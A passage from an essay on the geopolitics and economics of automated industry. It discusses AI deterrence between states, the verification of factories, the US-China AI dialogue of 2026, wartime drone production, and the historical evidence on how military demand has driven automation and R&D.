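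Democracies have also made this choice when they felt threatened. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942, and military spending soon took about 40% of national output. Private investors might not need to be forced if robots paid for themselves within months. An authoritarian government can also force through bad investments. In 1958, China had millions of people make steel in small backyard furnaces, and much of the steel was useless. Such a government's advantage seems real for power lines and factories that someone already knows how to build, but weaker when officials have to discover which robots work.

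In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state saw a rival close to dominance through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

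If the threat is believable, it reduces the value of racing alone, as in the second column of the payoff table. It also counters Aschenbrenner's argument, because a visible American rush for dominance could provoke an attack that ends it. But each side would have to recognise when the other had gone too far. That is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, because AI improves gradually and much of the evidence is inside computers. A state that attacked too early could start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

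Past sabotage has usually delayed programmes rather than ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran later installed many more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

Sabotage would work best during the early build-out, while production depended on a few makers of chips and machine tools. It would be harder to stop robot factories this way once there were thousands of them. A state that expected an attack would have reason to hide and scatter its plants, which would later make it harder to check compliance with an agreement.

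### Whether states could check each other's factories

Factories are easier to find than software. Someone can copy a trained AI onto a few drives, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing. An automated economy needs mines, steelworks and power stations, and satellites can photograph all of them. Imports of ore and machine tools would provide further evidence.

Inspectors have monitored factories before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, where they could measure and X-ray large outgoing containers. The plant still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors had to tell the two apart. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah.

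Their task was still simpler than inspecting a robot industry would be, because they knew exactly what the treaty prohibited. Civilian robot factories would be legal, and a software change might convert their robots from construction to combat. The Soviet Union exploited a similar problem after signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections. It ran a huge secret programme, partly in institutes that did civilian research.

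A limit on the total number of robots or machine tools would therefore be easier to check than a promise to use them peacefully, but states would find it harder to accept because it would hold back civilian growth. Inspectors would also have to work quickly. A state that cheated for six months before anyone noticed would have 1.4 times its original production if production doubled every year, and eight times if it doubled every two months.

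Any agreement would probably have to cover the AI as well as the factories. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could turn promises about AI into claims that the other side can check. They describe verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and conclude that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper with Chinese and Western colleagues, so researchers in both countries are at least working on the problem together.

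### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

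If an AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, an incident channel could let the American government explain the accident before China treated it as an attack. The consultant Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited September results might be close to the most that relations allowed. He said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

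The next summit was in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

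Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The remark was still a change of position, because he had long argued that regulation would help China take the lead.

Both governments continued to compete. Four days before Trump's announcement, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with this competition. None of the announced measures would limit how many robots or factories either country could build,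 and a promise to keep a person involved in military decisions would leave both free to automate weapons production.

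## What military demand has done for automated production

Military demand can produce weapons that do soldiers' work without making arms factories more automated. An army that replaces scouts with hand-soldered drones needs fewer scouts, but its suppliers may need more workers. Military demand can also pay for machines that civilian industry later uses, whether or not they help an army. Binder expects full automation to reduce the need for both soldiers and arms workers, but so far these changes have mostly happened separately.

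### Weapons that do soldiers' work

Ukraine and Russia have used far more drones than any armies before them. Both governments announce production figures and have reasons to exaggerate them. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, collects several recent figures while arguing that the United States and Europe should build far more drones. Some of the figures below are only plans or forecasts.

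| Country | Number of drones | Period | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 2 million | 2024 | Officials' figure for production |
| Ukraine | 10,000 to 20,000 a day | Mid-2026 | Ferguson's figure for production and use |
| Ukraine | 10 million | 2026 | Volodymyr Zelensky's forecast |
| Russia | Over 1.5 million | 2024 | Vladimir Putin's figure for production |
| China | 8 to 15 million, including civilian drones | 2026 | Forecast |
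| United States | 300,000 | By 2027 | Target for military drones |

Ukraine's daily drone output amounts to between 3.7 and 7.3 million a year, so production would have to speed up considerably to reach ten million. The country uses up drones like ammunition. Ferguson repeats Ukraine's claim that it hit 180,000 targets in May 2026, or about 5,800 a day. If both the output and target figures are right, Ukraine made roughly two or three drones for every hit.

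Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people were still controlling most drones in Ukraine remotely. He expects swarms that work together without a pilot, but over several decades. Ferguson thinks AI is taking control much sooner than that. They may disagree partly about what counts as control. Some drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the pilot's signal, which increases the number of hits but doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed.

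A pilot who needs half an hour for each flight can fly 16 drones in an eight-hour shift. If software let the same pilot supervise ten at once, the number would rise to 160. Until software allows this, an army that wants to fly more drones has to train more pilots, just as a factory whose machines need tending has to hire more people to produce more.

Armies short of soldiers have a strong reason to remove this limit. By Ferguson's figures, Russia was losing 35,000 soldiers a month by mid-2026 and recruiting about 29,000. Ukraine, with a much smaller population, has struggled for years to find enough infantry.

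Ground robots could relieve the infantry more directly. Ukraine's government planned to supply 15,000 of them in 2025. The robots mostly carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, along roads that drones have made deadly for drivers. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Russia also uses small tracked robots but gives no reliable total. People operate nearly all of these machines by remote control, so the robots do more to keep soldiers out of danger than to reduce the number an army needs.

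Armies have also put little of their money into replacing people's judgement. Scharre estimates that AI accounts for about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks that countries are competing mainly to work out how to use the technology, and that armies rarely know what works until they fight.

### Arms factories that need fewer workers

The best measurements of how large military orders affect factories come from American aircraft plants in the Second World War. Economists had long known that plants that had built more aircraft needed fewer hours of labour to build the next one, and many concluded that workers learned by doing. But the government also sent orders to the plants it expected to do best, so good performance may have brought the orders.

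*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) used changes in military strategy to separate the effect of demand on productivity from the effect of productivity on demand. When commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose across bomber plants, whether or not a particular plant had improved. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand at each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. His data came from monthly reports that 61 plants had to send to the Army Air Force, covering 83 models.

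Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and equipment combined, by about a third of a percent. On that estimate, a plant with 30% more orders became about 10% more productive and needed about 18% more labour and equipment. Military demand reduced the work needed to build each aircraft and brought more workers into the industry.

Over the following year, the gains were 60 to 100% larger in plants that had started the war closer to full capacity. Ilzetzki explains that a plant with idle machines can meet new orders by using them, while a plant already at capacity has to find a better method. This fits the argument that scarcity encourages automation, although most of the improvements he describes were changes in organisation.

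Before the Second World War, aircraft makers built each order almost by hand to the buyer's specification. By the end of the war, nearly half the plants had adopted some form of mass production. Glenn L. Martin's factory in Baltimore installed a conveyor line that halved the hours needed for some parts of its aircraft. Companies also moved work to small feeder plants, whose share of the hours spent building a typical aircraft rose from 10% to 30%. Others paid for childcare, ran buses and offered prizes for perfect attendance, because a typical plant was losing 5 to 7% of its working hours to absence.

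These changes probably made later automation easier, since machines work best with standard parts that arrive steadily. But the detailed reports stopped when the war ended, so Ilzetzki could not check how long the gains lasted.

Drone makers have enormous orders, but people still do much of the final assembly. Ukrainian workers bolt frames together and solder motors to circuit boards, and volunteers have built drones at home. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that students from a vocational college and young women recruited from Africa were assembling drones at Russia's big plant in Alabuga.

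Constant redesign makes it hard to replace the people who assemble drones by hand. Ferguson says that product cycles in Ukraine now last weeks, because each side keeps finding ways to defeat the other's drones. A manufacturer would have to pay to adapt an automated workstation to each new design, while a person with a soldering iron can learn the design in a morning. The same adaptation cost makes robots a poor buy for small batches of furniture.

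Machines place components on drones' circuit boards and wind their small motors by the million, mostly in Chinese factories that grew by supplying phones, cameras and toys. Ferguson argues that large commercial markets increasingly determine military strength, and that the United States has fallen far behind China in drones, robots and batteries. China's DJI alone makes most of the world's civilian drones. Consumer spending thus paid for much of China's advantage in making weapons.

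American programmes have so far planned many more drones than they have delivered. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, which was to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The plan for 300,000 drones followed in December 2025. It begins with 30,000 at about $5,000 each and ends with an order for 150,000 at about $2,300 each. Makers might reach the lower price through automation, or through cheaper parts and simpler designs.

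Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, is investing about $1 billion in a factory in Ohio. It has said that the site will eventually employ more than 4,000 people. The company wants to remove the crew from combat aircraft, but it still expects to need many workers to build them.

Artillery shells suit automation much better than drones do. Their designs stay the same for decades, the steel is hot and heavy, and filling a shell with explosive is dangerous. In 2024, General Dynamics opened a heavily automated plant for the US Army in Mesquite, Texas, meant to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. Total American production of the main type, the 155 mm shell, rose from about 14,000 a month before the war in Ukraine to about 40,000 in 2025. The army had wanted 100,000 a month by the end of that year. The new lines fell behind schedule despite the money and the urgent need, and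 the national total does not measure how much labour each shell now takes.

### Machines that civilian industry later used

Machine tools cut metal into parts for all other machines, including more machine tools, so automating them matters more for an industrial explosion than automating the production of most other goods. The US military played a large part in automating machine tools. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) traces how this happened, using interviews with engineers and the project's records.

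Until the 1940s, a skilled machinist guided each cut with levers and wheels. General Electric and a smaller company, Gisholt, automated this in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. Under numerical control, which replaced this method, programmers calculated the cutting tool's path from a drawing and put it on tape as coded instructions, so no machinist had to make a part first.

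John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949. The Air Force needed wings and blades with curves that were hard to machine. Parsons passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working machine three years later. MIT and the Air Force campaigned to interest manufacturers, but only one toolmaker, Giddings and Lewis, invested its own money.

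In 1955 the Air Force created the market for numerically controlled machines by agreeing to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its suppliers' factories. Only one complete machine existed at the time. The Air Force also paid the suppliers to learn to use the machines. Toolmakers' spending on research rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959.

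The Air Force also influenced what kind of machine the toolmakers built. Toolmakers competed on performance and had no reason to build anything cheaply. APT, the programming language the Air Force favoured, could move a cutting tool along five axes at once, which helped with aircraft parts but required a large computer and highly skilled programmers. Aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited them, but their managers imposed APT because the Air Force was paying their costs. Noble thinks this held back simpler alternatives for a decade.

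*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how cheaper designs brought the technology into ordinary factories. American machines had sensors that checked the position of the cutting edge and corrected it. In the 1960s, Japanese toolmakers left these sensors out and relied on the tool moving as instructed. Their machines were much cheaper and, though not accurate enough for aircraft, were accurate enough for most other products. Japan's industry ministry supported these designs and encouraged companies to sell them at home before exporting. By 1981, Japan had over 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes and the United States had about 10%.

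Numerical control came into wide civilian use about twenty years after MIT demonstrated it, and the United States, which paid for the invention, lost most of the market. Once the machines spread, they replaced labour. Computer control came to lathes and boring machines sooner than to other tools, so Boustan and colleagues compared industries that relied on different types of tool. Between 1970 and 2010, the industries more exposed to computer control raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Many of the affected workers found manufacturing jobs outside metal goods, and union members largely escaped the losses.

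Some of Noble's conclusions go further than this evidence. In his book *Forces of Production*, he argues that rival methods were equally promising and lost because they left skilled workers in control. In an exchange of letters, Kuttner and Fallows questioned his gloomy view of the results. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool business, said that aerospace had fewer than 10% of the machines in use and that small workshops were benefiting most. Fallows admired the history but doubted that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills. Nobody can know how soon civilian companies would have developed numerical control on their own. The recording method suggests they would have automated machine tools somehow, perhaps later and more cheaply.

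### Defence research across whole economies

Numerical control is only one success, but economists have also tried to measure the average effect of defence research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether government money leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research and development (R&D). They used 23 years of data on 26 industries in rich countries, and records of individual French firms from 1980 to 2015.

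Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so simply comparing funding with growth would be misleading. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence budgets caused by wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which are unrelated to most industries' prospects. For example, if aerospace normally gets 30% of a country's defence R&D money and textiles get 1%, a $10 billion increase after an attack should bring $3 billion to aerospace and $100 million to textiles. If private research then grows faster in aerospace, the extra defence money is a likely cause.

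"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" finds that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D leads to 5 or 6% more private R&D. In the US aerospace industry in 2002, about $3 billion of defence R&D led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private R&D spending, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Companies in the same industry abroad also increased their research, which is good for civilian technology in general but not for a government that hoped to keep the benefits from its rivals.

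After the attacks of September 2001, US defence R&D grew by a third in three years. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised yearly productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. They also warn that their results do not show that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) compared the effects of defence and civilian research funding on business productivity. They examined research funding decisions at five large US agencies since the Second World War, selected the changes that other economic events were unlikely to have caused, and tracked productivity for 15 years after each one. When civilian funding raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. They found little evidence of a lasting rise after increases in defence funding.

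Their estimates for defence are imprecise, so they could have missed a benefit, or one could take longer than 15 years to appear. Numerical control, for example, would have looked like a failure after 15 years. But the two papers agree that defence research is an unreliable way to make the whole economy more productive, so a government that mainly wanted robots for building houses would do better to fund those robots directly.

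Some military projects have produced nothing usable for a long time. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a ten-year programme in machine intelligence that cost about $1 billion. One of its projects was a driverless vehicle that the army hoped would lead to a robot scout. By 1987 the vehicle could follow an empty road at about 20 km/h, but shadows confused it, and DARPA soon ended the work. In 2000, Congress set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the army missed it by a wide margin.

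Some of the benefits came much later and went to other people. DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and none finished. Five finished the next year's race, and Google hired several of the engineers for the project that became Waymo. DARPA also paid Boston Dynamics to develop a four-legged robot to carry equipment for the Marines, who shelved it in 2015 because it was too noisy. The first version of Atlas, the humanoid that Hyundai's union opposes, was another DARPA project.

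How the military asks for technology also matters. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied small research awards from two kinds of US Air Force competition. Some specified exactly what the Air Force wanted, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint. Others let companies propose anything the Air Force might need. Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one, because the two groups should have been similar in other ways.

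Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11 percentage points and its chance of a patent by 9 points. Winning a tightly specified award raised neither, though it did make a company more likely to win another such award. The awards covered all kinds of technology, so the results are only indirect evidence about automation, but they suggest that the Air Force got more from companies that were already developing something for civilian customers.

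### How military demand can slow automation

Secrecy keeps other companies from copying useful methods, which Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest is one reason defence research seems to do so little for productivity. Numerical control spread partly because the Air Force wanted its suppliers to adopt it and publicised it widely. A military that believed its robot factories gave it a lead over its rivals would have an incentive to keep their methods secret.

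Small orders discourage automation too. Ferguson points out that the United States buys only hundreds or thousands of each type of missile a year, at millions of dollars apiece. If an automated line costs $50 million and saves $20,000 on each missile, it has to make 2,500 missiles to pay for itself. That takes six months at 5,000 a year and five years at 500 a year. A company that expects orders to fall when the war ends may prefer to hire temporary workers.

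Custom designs make each order smaller still. In the Second World War, the US military avoided this by buying standard aircraft and modifying them at separate centres, which let the main factories run without interruption. In peacetime, armed forces have often asked for special versions from the start.

Export controls divide the market, so makers have to spread design costs over fewer units. Designing a robot for $500 million adds $5,000 to the price of each unit if the maker sells 100,000, and $25,000 if controls limit sales to 20,000. China has restricted exports of drone parts since 2023 and of some rare-earth magnets, which motors need, since 2025. American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with important Chinese parts. In the short run, such rules make drones scarcer and more expensive. They may eventually speed up automation in the United States, because an American factory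 that cannot buy cheap Chinese motors has to make them with American labour or with machines.

Military work can also take engineers from civilian projects. If a country has a fixed number of robotics engineers, each one an arms company hires is unavailable to work on farm machinery or hospital robots, and higher defence spending mostly raises engineers' pay. Moretti and colleagues found the opposite on average, perhaps because government contracts pay for laboratories and knowledge that companies can reuse. But their data mostly come from years when defence research grew moderately, and a country in an all-out race would be more likely to run out of engineers.

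Unlike other machines, weapons also do not produce anything. If the invented country with only a steelworks and a machine works put a quarter of its output into weapons, after five years it would have about half the machines it would have had without building weapons. A government that expects a war in ten years therefore has a military reason to build machine tools first, while one that expects a war next year has to build drones now and accept slower industrial growth.

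The harm to civilians depends on which materials run short. Explosives and nitrogen fertiliser are both made from ammonia. During the First World War, Germany used so much nitrogen for explosives that farmers had far too little, and harvests fell while the British blockade kept out imported food. In the Second World War, the US government limited production of new farm machinery, even though farms were losing workers to the army and the factories. Similar shortages could appear early in a robot build-out, when an army and a water company might want the same motors and machine tools.

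Wartime investment has sometimes helped civilians later. The United States built ten ammonia plants for explosives during the Second World War, and many of them made fertiliser afterwards. In 1942 there was barely enough penicillin to treat a few patients, but the military wanted it for wounded soldiers, and the government brought in more than 20 companies to make it. They replaced rows of glass bottles with large fermentation tanks and had over two million doses ready for the Normandy landings in June 1944. American civilians could not buy it freely until the following spring.
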